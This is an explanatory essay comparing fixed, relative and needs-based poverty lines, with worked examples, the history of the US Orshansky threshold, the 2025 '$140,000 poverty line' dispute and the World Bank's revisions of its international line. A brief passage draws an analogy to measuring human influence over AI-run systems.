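# Fixed, relative and needs-based poverty lines, and what each would imply for tracking human influence over AI-run systems

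## What a poverty line is, and what it means for one to move

A poverty line is the level of income or consumption below which a person counts as poor. The poverty rate is the share of a population below that line. Governments and international organisations use the two numbers to track whether poverty is rising or falling, to compare places, and to judge whether a policy has worked. Around 1900, the English researcher Seebohm Rowntree drew a poverty line for York by estimating the cost of a nutritionally adequate diet and adding sums for clothing and rent, as Ruggeri Laderchi, Saith and Stewart recount in *Does it matter that we don't agree on the definition of poverty?* (2003).

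Incomes, prices and opinions about what a decent life requires all change after a poverty line is drawn. Whoever maintains the line has to decide whether to keep it fixed, move it with the population's incomes, or tie it to a list of needs that experts revise from time to time. That decision can determine whether poverty appears to have risen or fallen in the last year.

### What goes into the count

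Decerf (2022), in *Absolute and Relative Poverty Measurement*, writes *y* for a person's income, *m* for the income standard of the society (usually the median), and *z(m)* for the poverty line. A person is poor if *y* is less than *z(m)*, and the poverty rate is the share of the population that is poor. A fixed line and a relative line differ only in the function *z*, which determines what happens to the line when *m* changes.

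The median income is the one that half the population falls below. Statisticians often prefer it to the mean because a few very large incomes barely affect it. However, Decerf notes that measures based on the median can give strange results when inequality changes.

Surveys usually record the income of a household, while the poverty rate counts individuals. A family of four needs more money than a person living alone, but not four times as much, since its members share a kitchen and a roof. Statisticians therefore divide household income by an "equivalent size". Eurostat's *Glossary:Equivalised income* gives the European Union's scale, which assigns a weight of 1.0 to the first adult, 0.5 to every other person aged 14 or over, and 0.3 to each younger child. A couple with two small children has an equivalent size of 2.1, so a household income of 42,000 gives each of them an adjusted income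 of 20,000, the same as a person living alone on 20,000. Most studies also assume that members of a household share its income equally, though often they don't. Decerf points to a growing literature that tries to estimate how households actually divide their resources.

Two further adjustments concern prices. An amount is in real terms when statisticians have removed the effect of inflation, so that a higher amount buys more goods. Purchasing power parity (PPP) adjusts for price differences between countries, using a rate that converts an amount in one currency into the amount that buys the same goods in another. If a basket of goods costs 3 dollars in the United States and 60 units of local currency elsewhere, the PPP rate for that basket is 20 units to the dollar, regardless of the market exchange rate.

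The poverty rate depends only on which side of the line each person is on, so it doesn't change when someone falls from just under the line to near destitution. Economists have other measures that account for distance from the line, such as the poverty gap ratio, which averages everyone's shortfall as a fraction of the line and counts people above it as zero. These measures also need a line, so choosing one comes first.

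### The main designs

A fixed line, which much of the literature calls an absolute line, keeps the same purchasing power over time. A relative line is a constant share of the current median, such as 60 percent. A needs budget sets the line at the total cost of what a household requires.

Developing countries usually use fixed poverty lines, and most rich countries use relative ones, with the United States as the best-known exception. The *Handbook on Poverty and Inequality* observes that today's American poverty rate is comparable with the rate a decade ago because the line changes only with inflation. Eurostat's *Glossary:At-risk-of-poverty rate* cautions that its relative rate measures low income in comparison with other residents of the country, which need not mean a low standard of living.

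A needs budget doesn't quite belong on the same list as fixed and relative lines, because it is a way to construct a line rather than to update one. *Is There Such a Thing as an Absolute Poverty Line Over Time?* (Fisher 1995) takes this distinction from a Canadian paper. People use the word "absolute" for both construction and updating. The most common needs budget, the cost of basic needs, starts from a food basket that matches the habits of the poor and adds an allowance for everything else. If poor households spend half their budget on food, the line is twice the cost of the basket. Ten years later, the agency in charge can raise the line with prices only, which makes it a fixed line, or draw up a new budget, which may move the line a long way.

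The same distinction explains the anchored line, a relative line frozen at its value in a chosen year and then adjusted only for prices. A United Nations guide to poverty measurement lists it among the relative lines, which is right about how it is constructed, but once frozen it is updated like a fixed line. From here on, "fixed" and "relative" describe how a line is updated, as they do in most of Fisher's paper.

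Hybrid lines have a fixed floor and rise with the median, but less than proportionally. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes one simple way to get a line that moves by less than the median, which is to take a weighted average of a fixed line and a relative one.

### How far a line moves: the income elasticity

A single number places these designs on one scale. The income elasticity of the line is the percentage by which the line rises when the median rises by one percent:

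elasticity = (percentage change in the line) ÷ (percentage change in the median)

Both changes are in real terms. For small changes, the elasticity is (*dz/dm*) × (*m/z*). A fixed line does not respond to the median, so its elasticity is 0. A relative line is *z = bm*, with *b* equal to 0.6 for instance, so its elasticity is *b* × *m/(bm)* = 1. For a weighted average of the two, the elasticity equals the share of the line that comes from the relative part. That share grows with the median, so the line behaves more like a relative one as a society gets richer.

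The elasticity also describes how people have changed poverty lines without following a rule. Fisher reports that the economist Robert Kilpatrick reanalysed budgets that American experts drew up between 1905 and 1960. The experts had listed needs without looking at the general distribution of income. Yet for each one percent rise in real disposable income per head (the studies used this, not the median), the "minimum subsistence" budgets rose by 0.75 percent and the more generous "minimum comfort" budgets by 0.998 percent. The decimals deserve some caution because the underlying series filled in years without a budget by interpolation, so it contains fewer independent observations than it seems to. Still, an elasticity of zero looks very hard to defend for that period. In 1960 dollars, the subsistence budget for a family of four rose from $1,360 in 1908 to $2,660 in 1960.

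### Five households

Suppose five people each live alone, with real incomes of 10, 14, 20, 30 and 50 thousand a year. The median is 20, so a relative poverty line set at 60 percent of the median is 12, and one of the five is poor. From this starting point, the economy could grow, with the larger gains going to the top three, or it could slump, with the larger losses falling on the same three. In each case, one statistician recalculates the relative line from the new median, while another keeps it at 12.

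| | Incomes | Median | 60 percent line | Poor, relative line | Poor, line held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 14, 20, 30, 50 | 20 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| After growth | 13, 17, 30, 45, 75 | 30 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| After a slump | 10, 13, 16, 24, 40 | 16 | 9.6 | 0 | 1 |

After the growth, the statistician using the relative line finds that the poverty rate has doubled from 20 to 40 percent, while the one using the fixed line finds that it has fallen to zero. Both are correct. The second household can buy about a fifth more than before, but its income has gone from 70 percent of the median to 57 percent, and only that ratio matters under a relative line.

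The slump produces an odder result. The poorest household's income doesn't change, but the household leaves relative poverty because the median falls. Most people would call that perverse. The fixed line at least doesn't show an improvement, since there is one household below it both before and after the slump. But neither poverty rate rises, even though four of the five households lose income. The second household's income drops from 14 to 13 without crossing either line, and a rate changes only when a household crosses one.

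These results depend on incomes changing unevenly. Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's research department, states in *A Relative Question* (2012) that if all incomes grow in the same proportion, poverty falls under a fixed line and stays the same under a relative one. Had everyone in the example gained 50 percent, the incomes would be 15, 21, 30, 45 and 75. One household would still be poor under the relative line, and none under the fixed line. Had everyone lost 20 percent, one household would again be poor under the relative line, and two under the fixed line. So the poverty rate under a relative line does not change when everyone loses the same proportion of their income, however large the loss. A relative line set below the median also can never put more than half the population in poverty.

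A line that is half fixed and half relative moves more than a fixed line and less than a relative one. It starts at 12 and rises to 15 after the uneven growth or falls to 10.8 after the uneven slump, an elasticity of 0.5 in both directions. It counts one poor household in all three rows of the table. That steady count could be read as balance, but it could also mean that the line has averaged away two real changes, the gain in what the poorest can buy and the decline in their position relative to everyone else.

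The choice of line also matters in real data, not just in the five-household example. Decerf's survey cites work by Notten and De Neubourg in which switching from a fixed line to a relative one often changed whether poverty had risen or fallen. The switch also often changed which of two countries had more poverty at the same date.

### Three reasons a line's number changes

So far the line of 12 has either stayed fixed or moved with the median. In practice, even an agency committed to a fixed line publishes a new number every few years, and the change can have three different causes.

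The first is repricing, a change made only because prices changed. This is routine when all prices rise together. If they rise by 10 percent, a line of 12 becomes 13.2 and buys exactly what it bought before. When food becomes more expensive and clothing cheaper, households switch what they buy. According to Decerf, the statistician may then have to choose between keeping the line close to what poor people now consume and keeping it at a constant level of welfare. A careless choice of price index can then make a fixed line drift.

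Remeasurement is a change to the line made because the survey or price data behind it improved. Suppose that a new questionnaire picks up meals eaten away from home, which the old one missed, and recorded consumption goes up by 8 percent for everybody. If the line stays the same, measured poverty falls even though nobody lives any better, so the line has to go up too. It is safe to compare years within one vintage, meaning a single release of the series, computed throughout with the same data and methods. Comparing an old year from an old release with a new year from a new one mixes real changes in poverty with changes in how it is measured.

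A change of standard is different, because the line moves when people come to think that more, or less, is necessary. Ruggeri Laderchi and colleagues note that Rowntree added a bath and a garden to his minimum requirements in his second study of York, in the 1930s. China doubled its national line from 90 cents to $1.80 a day. Ravallion gives both figures in constant 2005 purchasing power, so inflation cannot explain the increase. A relative line makes this kind of change automatically at each update, in exact proportion to the median.

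Actual revisions tend to combine the causes, which can be hard to separate and can't be identified from the old and new numbers alone. The World Bank's *Measuring Poverty* attributes the upward adjustments of its global lines to living costs, improved measures of household consumption, and changes in countries' own national lines. The last of these is ambiguous, because a country may change its line after a better survey or after changing its mind about what counts as poor. Our World in Data describes the increase in the international line to $3.00 a day in June 2025 as partly inflation and partly a real rise that followed higher national lines. A post on the World Bank's data blog connects the new lines to better methods of measuring consumption in low-income countries, while for middle-income countries the World Bank (2025) acknowledges rising standards of what it means to be poor.

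These points also apply to quantities other than income. Ruggeri Laderchi and colleagues point out that nobody could have listed literacy among the basic needs before writing was invented. The same goes for any quantity that changes slowly while people's idea of enough changes with it, and human influence over AI-run systems may be one. An AI-run system is an institution or process in which AI makes most of the operating decisions, and human influence over it is the extent to which people can change what it does in the direction they intend. If everyone's influence shrank a little every year, a comparison with the current typical level would show no loss, just as the relative line shows none when all five households lose a fifth of their income. Somebody has to decide whether the reference point should be a past level, the current typical level, or a list of what people need to be able to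 change.

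## Lines fixed in purchasing power: the United States threshold

The United States has used the same official poverty line since the 1960s. The government raises it every year for inflation but has never recalculated it from scratch, so the country has about sixty years of experience with a line fixed in purchasing power.

### How Mollie Orshansky drew the line

In 1963 the Social Security Administration, which runs the American public pension system, asked researcher Mollie Orshansky to report on child poverty. According to Marketplace's *How we measure poverty lines* (2014), the United States had no official poverty line, so she devised one.

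According to *Remembering Mollie Orshansky*, she had worked at least 15 years earlier with the Agriculture Department's food plans, which are nutritious diets at different cost levels. In the 1950s she also directed the collection and analysis of data on what American households ate and spent.

She began with the cost of the department's "economy" plan, a diet meant for temporary or emergency use. Then she needed a way to get from food to everything else a family buys. The department's 1955 survey, as HHS, the federal health department, recounts, showed that families of three or more spent about a third of their after-tax income on food. So she multiplied the cost of the plan by three. If *F* is the cost of the food plan and *s* is the share of income that goes on food, then:

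poverty line = *F* ÷ *s*

For a non-farm couple with two children, this gave a line of $3,165 a year (The American Prospect, 1994), which implies a food budget of $1,055, or about 72 cents per person per day. Orshansky also calculated more generous lines from the department's "low-cost" plan, including $3,995 for the same family, but hardly anyone used them.

The threshold combines a diet meant for a family in trouble with a food share that, as Fisher points out, belongs to the average American family of 1955. Orshansky didn't draw up an itemised budget for a poor family. She multiplied the cost of the emergency diet by three, which in effect assumes that a family that cuts its food spending to the emergency level cuts all its other spending in the same proportion. Sixty years later, a public argument about the poverty line depended on this assumption.

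The President's 1964 economic report used a flat $3,000 line for families of every size. In 1969 a committee of government agencies adopted Orshansky's 1963 thresholds and tied them to the cost of living. Scott Winship of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, recounts this history in *How Not to Redefine Poverty* (2025) and adds that nobody has since revisited the diet or the multiplier. There are now 48 thresholds, which depend on family size, the number of children and whether the head of the household is under 65. The American line therefore began as a rough needs budget, and the government has updated it as a fixed line.

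### The threshold then and now

Median family income was about $6,200 in 1963, so Orshansky's $3,165 threshold was about half of it. By 2024 the threshold for a couple with two children had risen to $31,812, ten times the original number, but the median had risen much faster. Jeremy Horpedahl's *The Poverty Line is Not $140,000* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) puts median family income in 2024 at $105,800, which makes the threshold 30 percent of the median. Noah Smith's *The "$140,000 poverty line" is very silly* (Noahpinion) gives a median of $125,700 for families of exactly four, which lowers the share to 25 percent.

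The gap is still widening. The Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026) gives a median household income of $87,460 for 2025. (This is lower than the family median because households include people who live alone.) WYSO's *Family income rose and poverty fell in 2025* (2026) reports that this was a 2.6 percent rise after inflation. Because the threshold rises only with prices, it fell about another 2.5 percent relative to median household income that year.

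The official poverty rate fell over the same year from 10.7 to 10.2 percent, which left 34.5 million people below the line. Horpedahl and Winship, writing in November 2025, both gave the 2024 rate as 10.6 percent. Combining the 2024 rate from their articles with the 2025 rate from the new release would give a fall of 0.4 points instead of 0.5.

### The case for leaving it alone

Winship concedes that the level of the line is arbitrary, and Orshansky herself called her thresholds "arbitrary, but not unreasonable". But Winship insists that the line's purchasing power should stay the same once a level is chosen, because only then can people see whether poverty has risen or fallen. The official poverty rate fell from 19.5 percent in 1963 to 10.6 percent in 2024. If the line had stayed at half the median, the rate would have mixed what poor families can buy with how far they are from the median.

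He goes further and claims that the level hardly matters. His evidence is a study by Richard Burkhauser and colleagues, who counted taxes and non-cash benefits as well as cash income and used a different price index. When they set the line so that 19.5 percent of Americans were poor in 1963, the rate for 2019 was 1.6 percent. When they set it so that 10.5 percent were poor in 2019, the rate for 1963 was 70 percent. Poverty fell either way, but by 18 percentage points under the first line and about 60 under the second, so the level matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know how much has changed.

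The other argument for freezing the line is that nobody can loosen the test without people noticing. Without a freeze, a change to the government's food plans could move the line. Horpedahl estimates that the 2021 revision of the "thrifty" plan raised its cost by about 21 percent on top of food inflation. The plan now costs a family of four about $12,000 a year, against roughly $10,200 for the old version at current prices. If the official line were still three times the current plan, this one decision would have raised it from about $30,600 to about $36,100, and a later government could have lowered it in the same way. More complicated measures are also easier to get wrong by accident. The Census Bureau (2026) had to revise its Supplemental Poverty Measure, a second series with a broader count of income, after another agency found errors in the thresholds for 2019 to 2024.

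The original level of a fixed line can still be chosen for political reasons. Winship suspects that President Johnson's wish to call a fifth of the country poor strongly influenced the $3,000 line of 1964. The government also kept the original definition of income, which counts only cash before tax, so food stamps, housing subsidies and refundable tax credits can grow without directly lifting anyone over the threshold. Winship lists this among the reasons why the official rate understates how far poverty has fallen.

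### A small error over fifty years

A fixed line keeps its purchasing power only if the price index is right. Suppose the index rises half a percent faster each year than the true cost of living. After one year the line is too high by half a percent, which hardly matters. But next year's increase starts from the inflated figure, so the errors multiply:

1.005⁵⁰ ≈ 1.28

If the price index used to update the line overstates inflation by half a percent a year, the supposedly fixed line buys 28 percent more after 50 years than it did at the start. It buys 13 percent more if the yearly error is a quarter of a percent, and 64 percent more if the error is one percent. If the index instead understates inflation by half a percent a year, the line loses 22 percent of its real value over the same period.

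Winship thinks the index behind the official thresholds overstates inflation, and says most experts agree that the most-used indexes do. He doesn't estimate the size of the error, and the study by Burkhauser and colleagues doesn't isolate it, because it changed the definition of income at the same time. If the overstatement had been half a percentage point a year from 1963 to 2024, a line with the purchasing power of Orshansky's original would now be about $23,500 instead of $31,812. Some people officially counted as poor would then be able to buy considerably more than the poor of 1963 could.

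Errors in the price index weaken the claim that a frozen line can't change unnoticed. A revision of the diet or the multiplier would be announced and debated, but an index error stays hidden because people expect the threshold to rise each year.

### What people came to mean by poverty

Even a perfect price index would leave the second problem, which is that people's idea of poverty changes. Fisher's 1995 review has the most extensive evidence on this. Besides the expert budgets described above, whose "minimum subsistence" level had an elasticity of 0.75, the review compares older American poverty lines with Orshansky's in constant dollars. Those from before the First World War were generally 43 to 54 percent of her threshold. One from 1935 was 65 percent, and one for 1957 was 88 percent.

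In 1907 the researcher Margaret Byington described families as living well on incomes worth 92 percent of Orshansky's later poverty threshold. Fisher remarks that in 1965 no reasonable person would have said that families lived well on that amount.

The contents of the budgets help explain the rise. A subsistence budget from 1908 allowed a family four rooms, but no electricity or transport. The 1960 version allowed five rooms, electricity for lights, a refrigerator and an iron, and 520 fares a year. Some of these additions are comforts, but others are closer to requirements. A worker who lives too far from a job to walk has to pay to get there. Fisher quotes the economist David Hamilton, who argued in 1962 that new goods spread through a society until people can't take part in it successfully without them.

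Ordinary people's answers moved in the same direction. Since 1946 the Gallup polling organisation has repeatedly asked Americans for the smallest weekly amount that a couple with two children needs to "get along" in their community. Fisher reports analyses of the answers by Robert Kilpatrick, Irving Leveson, Lee Rainwater and Denton Vaughan. Rainwater found that the answers stayed at a steady share of average income, while the other analyses adjusted the answers for inflation. The table lists the results alongside Kilpatrick's results for two other kinds of expert budget.

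| Evidence | Period | Income measure | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Minimum adequacy" budgets (Kilpatrick) | 1905–1960 | Disposable income per head | 0.88 |
| New York "minimum comfort" budgets (Kilpatrick) | 1903–1959 | Disposable income per head | 0.84 |
| Gallup answers (Kilpatrick) | 1957–1971 | Disposable income per head; median family income | about 0.6 |
| Gallup answers (Leveson) | 1947–1973 | Median family income | 0.65–0.67 |
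| Gallup answers (Rainwater) | 1950–1986 | Average household income; consumption per couple | 1.0 |
| Gallup answers (Vaughan) | 1947–1989 | Median income of four-person families, before tax / after tax | 0.65 / 0.80 |

The four Gallup rows draw on largely the same answers, so they shouldn't count as four separate confirmations. Rainwater's figure is probably higher partly because he used a different measure of income and averages instead of medians. Kilpatrick's results statistically rule out both 0 and 1, so they fit neither a fixed line nor a fully relative one. The amounts people named were also higher than Orshansky's line. Fisher assumes that answers to a question about poverty itself would have moved in a similar way, which seems reasonable.

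People who answered Gallup's question raised the standard without realizing it. Each generation named a sum that seemed necessary at the time, with no way of knowing what others had answered ten years before or what that amount would be in today's money. Orshansky was aware of the pattern before she built her own line, writing in 1960 that "the standard of adequacy changes with time".

These elasticities give a rough estimate of where the American line might be if it had risen in line with public opinion. Median family income in 2024, deflated by the threshold's own price adjustments, was about 1.7 times its 1963 level. Multiplying $31,812 by 1.7 raised to the power of the elasticity gives about $45,000 for an elasticity of 0.65, about $47,000 for 0.75, and about $54,000 for 1. These figures are extrapolations, because the evidence in Fisher's review stops around 1990.

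Winship could accept every number in the table and still oppose raising the line, on the grounds that a standard that rises with income hides the progress he wants to measure. The elasticities describe how people use the word "poverty", and whether official statistics should follow that use is a separate question. But the elasticities do make it misleading to read the official rate, which is the share of Americans who fall below a standard from 1963, as the share who are poor by today's standards.

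### The $140,000 dispute

This mismatch became the subject of public argument in November 2025. Michael W. Green, chief strategist at the investment firm Simplify Asset Management, published an essay titled "My Life Is a Lie" on his Substack newsletter on 23 November, according to Mauldin Economics. The Free Press carried a shorter version two days later. In that version, *The Valley of Death*, Green (2025) described his shock on learning that the poverty line was still three times the cost of a minimum diet in 1963, adjusted for inflation. He thought the line had made sense when a family could rent or buy a home on one income and childcare barely existed as a market, but was now "a lie".

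Green proposed keeping Orshansky's method and updating the food share. He said most families now spend only 5 to 7 percent of their budget on food at home, so the multiplier should be 16 instead of three, and the line for a family of four should be close to $140,000.

Green's calculation can be reconstructed from the 2024 federal poverty guideline for a family of four, $31,200, which differs slightly from the Census threshold. Dividing by three gives a food budget of $10,400. Multiplying that by 16, Green's stated multiplier, gives $166,400, which is above his published range of $130,000 to $150,000. Winship reached that range by assuming a food share of 7 or 8 percent. Most of the disagreement is about whose food spending, and which food, the formula should include.

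| Food spending used | Share of budget | Multiplier | Line for a family of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average family in 1955, all food | about 33% | 3 | $31,200 |
| Average household in 2023, all food | 12.9% | 7.75 | $80,620 |
| Average household, food at home only | 7–8% | 12.5–14.3 | $130,000–$148,570 |
| Poorest households today | about 33% | about 3 | about $31,200 |

The third row is mistaken because Orshansky's one-third share covered all food, including restaurant meals, while Green's share leaves those meals out. Winship and Smith both showed that correcting this lowers the line to about $80,000.

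The last row comes from Smith's observation that the poorest Americans still spend about a third of their income on food. He argues that Orshansky based her multiplier on what poor people spent, and that Green was wrong to use middle-class spending instead. This is hard to reconcile with Fisher, who traces the one third to the average family. On this point, Green was closer to Orshansky's procedure than Smith allows, and repeating her steps literally would give a line far above $31,812.

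Winship's main objection to repeating them rests on Engel's law, the finding that people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. Green took the falling share to mean that everything else had become harder to afford. But Winship calculates that the average household spent about $10,000 on food in both 1960 and 2023, in 2023 dollars, while median family income rose by nearly $55,000. The share fell mostly because families had more to spend on other things.

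A little algebra shows what this does to the line. The food share *s* is average food spending *S* divided by average income *Y*, so Orshansky's formula becomes:

poverty line = *F* ÷ (*S*/*Y*) = *Y* × (*F*/*S*)

If the real cost of the diet and average food spending both stay the same, then *F*/*S* is constant and the line rises in proportion to average income (an elasticity of 1). The same formula therefore produces a fixed line if the government only adjusts the result for inflation, but nearly a relative line if it keeps updating the food share. Smith notes that the corrected figure of $80,000 is about 64 percent of the median for a family of four, close to the 60 percent that many relative lines use. Smith also imagines Americans so rich that they spend one millionth of their income on food. The updated formula would then put the poverty line at a million times the cost of a basic diet,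 however well everybody lived.

Green also did a second calculation that didn't depend on the multiplier. He added up a year's costs for two working parents and two children in New Jersey: $32,773 for childcare, $23,267 for housing, $14,717 for food, $14,828 for transport, $10,567 for healthcare and $21,857 for "other essentials". With about $18,500 in taxes, the total is roughly $136,500.

Horpedahl replied that Green had treated these average amounts as minimums. An average family's food spending includes restaurant meals, whereas the thrifty plan costs about $12,000. Families need full-time childcare for perhaps five years per child, so a permanent budget shouldn't include it at the full rate. Smith found that "other essentials" included $8,810 for a category that covers pets, hobbies and entertainment. In AEI's *The Real Math of Survival?* (2025), Winship added up average spending for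 married parents whose children are all under six, the group with the highest childcare costs. Without the "other essentials", Green's total was $114,652 and Winship's was $92,222.

These corrections are persuasive about the total, but average spending can also understate need. A family that can't afford childcare spends nothing on it, which lowers the average. Smith's check on what families actually have is therefore more useful than more averages. If $140,000 were the poverty line, more than half of four-person families would be poor, yet only about 8 percent of Americans lack health insurance, and more than 80 percent of four-person households have at least two cars.

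In Marginal Revolution's *The myth of the $140,000 poverty line* (2025), Tyler Cowen objected that prices are high largely because demand is high, which can only happen if many more Americans can afford to buy. This is a fair point about the country as a whole, but it applies less to a household whose income has grown slowly, since that household faces the higher prices too.

Green soon abandoned the number. According to Reason's *The Poverty Line Isn't a Vibe* (2025), he wrote in a follow-up post that its accuracy had not been "the point". He turned instead to how benefits shrink as a family's earnings rise, which is a real but separate problem.

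Part of Green's complaint holds even after the corrections. *The $140,000 Question*, a LessWrong essay that harshly criticizes his arithmetic, quotes an explanation from the policy analyst Matt Bruenig. If a society moves from a 20-hour working week to a 40-hour one, people who keep working 20 hours can no longer afford a normal life, because the standard for a normal life has risen even though nothing they buy has become more expensive. The essay adds that some of the increase is compulsory, because the law no longer allows people to buy the cheaper and worse goods of 1963.

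A fixed line can't reflect this kind of change, which is much the same as the one Fisher found in the old budgets and the Gallup answers. The change is also much smaller than Green's figure suggests. The LessWrong essay's guess at the right number for a family of four is around $50,000, within the $45,000 to $54,000 range that Fisher's elasticities imply.

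## The World Bank's international line and its revisions

The United States drew its poverty line once and has raised it with prices ever since. The World Bank, which keeps the most widely used statistics on global poverty, instead derives its international line again every few years from the poverty lines that poor countries have set for themselves, then recalculates the count for all past years. Under the latest version, from June 2025, people who live on less than $3.00 a day count as extremely poor.

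The amounts are in international dollars, the unit of PPP conversion, so $3.00 buys what three dollars bought in the United States in 2021. A traveller who changed three US dollars at a bank in a poor country could usually buy more than that.

### From national lines to a single number

The calculation begins with a collection of national poverty lines, which the World Bank recently expanded to 1,747 lines from 163 countries. Many governments set different lines for different regions or kinds of household, so the Bank derives a single line from each country's official poverty rate. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) gives the example of Ethiopia, whose official rate for 2015 was 23.5 percent. In the Bank's own data for that year, 23.5 percent of Ethiopians consumed $2.59 a day or less, in 2021 prices, so $2.59 becomes the Ethiopian line.

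For each country, the economists then choose the line closest to the year of the price data. They keep only the lines of countries that the Bank classed as low-income when those lines were set, and take the median. According to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), 23 countries qualified, and the median was Burkina Faso's 2022 line of $3.04. Rounding to the nearest ten cents gave $3.00.

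The choice of group of countries matters a great deal because richer countries set higher poverty lines. The comparable figure is $1.48 for the Democratic Republic of Congo, $31.98 for France and $43.16 for Norway.

The procedure uses PPP rates twice, once for the national lines and once for people's consumption. Write *y* for what a person in country *c* consumes per day in local currency, *P* for a country's PPP rate and *L* for its national line. The person is extremely poor if

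*y* ÷ *P*(*c*) < median of *L*(*j*) ÷ *P*(*j*), taken over the low-income countries *j*

If new price data lowered every country's PPP rate by 10 percent, the poverty line and people's incomes, both measured in dollars, would rise in the same proportion, and the same people would count as poor. American inflation therefore raises the dollar figure without adding anyone to the count. The count changes when prices move differently in different countries, when surveys change, or when governments revise their lines. When the line went from $1.90 to $2.15 in 2022, the global poverty rate fell by only 0.2 percentage points, from 9.3 to 9.1 percent, according to the research organisation Development Initiatives.

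### Six versions since 1990

The World Bank's *Further strengthening how we measure global poverty* dates the line's revisions to 2001, 2008, 2015, 2022 and 2025. The table's fourth column converts each version of the line into 2021 dollars using only the US consumer price index.

| Introduced | Line | Price year | In 2021 US dollars | Rule | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.00 | 1985 | $2.52 | Value near which several lines fell | Six very poor countries |
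| 2001 | $1.08 | 1993 | $2.03 | Median | The ten lowest lines in the original collection |
| 2008 | $1.25 | 2005 | $1.73 | Mean | 15 very poor countries |
| 2015 | $1.90 | 2011 | $2.29 | Mean | The same 15 |
| 2022 | $2.15 | 2017 | $2.38 | Median | 28 low-income countries |
| 2025 | $3.00 | 2021 | $3.00 | Median | 23 low-income countries |

The Bank maintains that its method for deriving the line has not changed, but this is true only of the last two versions. Earlier versions used other rules and other groups of countries. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2022) explains the group of 15 by the limited data available at the time.

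A higher number in the second column also does not mean a higher standard. The line's purchasing power in America fell by almost a third between the first version and the third. Yet the 2008 revision added about 400 million people to the count of poor people, according to the poverty researcher Michailis Moatsos in *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (The India Forum, 2025). The new price survey had found that many poor countries were more expensive than economists had assumed, so incomes there converted into fewer international dollars and more people fell below the line.

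### Where the extra 85 cents came from

In June 2025 the World Bank raised the line by 40 percent, from $2.15 to $3.00. *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption* (Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Bank's reasons for the change. Our World in Data took intermediate values from the same working paper, which can be used to roughly divide the increase into its parts.

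| Step | Line | Added | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old line, 2017 prices | $2.15 | | |
| American inflation, 2017 to 2021 | $2.38 | 23 cents | Repricing |
| New relative prices between countries | $2.46 | 8 cents | Repricing and remeasurement |
| New national lines, changes in the group, rounding | $3.00 | 54 cents | Mostly remeasurement, according to the Bank |

The 8 cents belong to two categories because new PPP rates reflect both how prices have moved and how well statisticians collected the prices. Changes in the group of countries had little effect because the old lines of those that dropped out (Azerbaijan, Benin, Nepal, Uzbekistan and Zimbabwe) lay on both sides of the median.

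The national lines account for most of the 54 cents. Several West African countries had introduced longer, more detailed questionnaires, which recorded more consumption, especially of non-food items. Their governments use cost-of-basic-needs lines and base the non-food allowance on what the surveys record, so the lines went up too. Foster and colleagues describe this as adapting the lines to the new measures of consumption, and the World Bank's data blog denies that the increase reflects "rising ambitions".

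If the Bank is right, the increase comes from remeasurement. Our World in Data lists the old and new poverty lines for seven of the countries. The last column is adjusted for the 11 percent inflation in the United States.

| Country | Old line (2017 prices) | New line (2021 prices) | Increase | Increase beyond inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | $2.16 | $3.04 | 41% | 27% |
| Central African Republic | $2.16 | $2.82 | 31% | 18% |
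| Chad | $2.66 | $3.42 | 29% | 16% |
| Guinea-Bissau | $2.28 | $3.47 | 52% | 37% |
| Mali | $1.95 | $3.41 | 75% | 58% |
| Niger | $1.87 | $2.39 | 28% | 15% |
| Togo | $2.17 | $3.51 | 62% | 46% |

Three of the old lines were within two cents of $2.15, so losing them was bound to shift the median. The increases also differ a lot, but this doesn't prove anything, because the old questionnaires may have missed more in Mali than in Niger and the countries' price data changed by different amounts. Still, a 58 percent increase seems too large to attribute to a better questionnaire alone. Some governments may also have decided that people need more, but we can't tell from the published lines how much of the increase came from that.

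Raising the line along with measured consumption makes sense within one country, but the international line also applies to countries that haven't changed their surveys. For someone in one of those countries who consumes $2.70 a day, the revision has the same effect as a change of standard. She was above the old line, even after adjusting it for inflation, and is below the new one, though neither her consumption nor the way it is recorded has changed.

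The Bank could answer that her country's old questionnaire probably misses some of her consumption, and that a better one would put her nearer to $3.00 or above it. That may well be true, but then the new line overstates poverty in her country until it adopts a better survey. The old line understated poverty in countries that had already improved their surveys. Governments design national lines for the survey data they have, as the World Bank explains, so one international line can't suit both kinds of survey.

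According to Our World in Data, Foster and colleagues remark that the lines of low-income countries now cluster around $2.00 and $3.40. The median of $3.04 lies between the two clusters, so adding or removing a few countries on either side could move it a long way. Foster and colleagues got similar values with other ways of averaging, which is some reassurance about this revision but doesn't show that the next one will be as robust.

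### A higher count and a larger success

The Bank introduced the new line together with new consumption data, which lowered the count of extremely poor people, while the higher line raised it. Before the revision, the Bank estimated that 692 million people would be extremely poor in 2024. Our World in Data calculates that the new data, with a line raised only for inflation to $2.38, would have reduced that estimate by roughly 150 million, to about 540 million. Raising the line to $3.00 added about 277 million, for a total of 817 million.

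The poorest look better off in the new data because India's new survey recorded more consumption and the new PPP rates showed lower living costs in low-income countries on average. Consumption at the 10th percentile of the world's population rose by 16 percent after inflation, while consumption at the global median hardly changed.

The World Bank raised its 2022 count of people in extreme poverty from 713 million to 838 million. This increase is also 125 million, which is why accounts of the revision cite the same figure for both years.

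At the same time, the Bank raised its estimate of how many people had escaped extreme poverty since 1990 from 1.3 to 1.5 billion. This estimate is the number of poor people in 1990 minus the number in 2022. It is a net figure, since many of the poor of 1990 have died and many of today's were not yet born. The revision raised the poverty rate for 2022 by 1.5 percentage points, which added 125 million people, and the rate for 1990 by 6 points, which added about 320 million in a world of 5.3 billion. The fall in the number of poor people therefore became about 200 million larger.

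Most of the increase in the early years' poverty counts came from East Asia, above all China. In 1990 a great many people there lived on amounts between the old line and the new one, and by 2022 they or their children were above both. Raising a fixed line makes past progress look bigger where people have moved from just under the new line to well above it, but only makes the present look worse where they haven't. The revision raised the 2022 count for Sub-Saharan Africa by 111 million and lowered South Asia's by 45 million.

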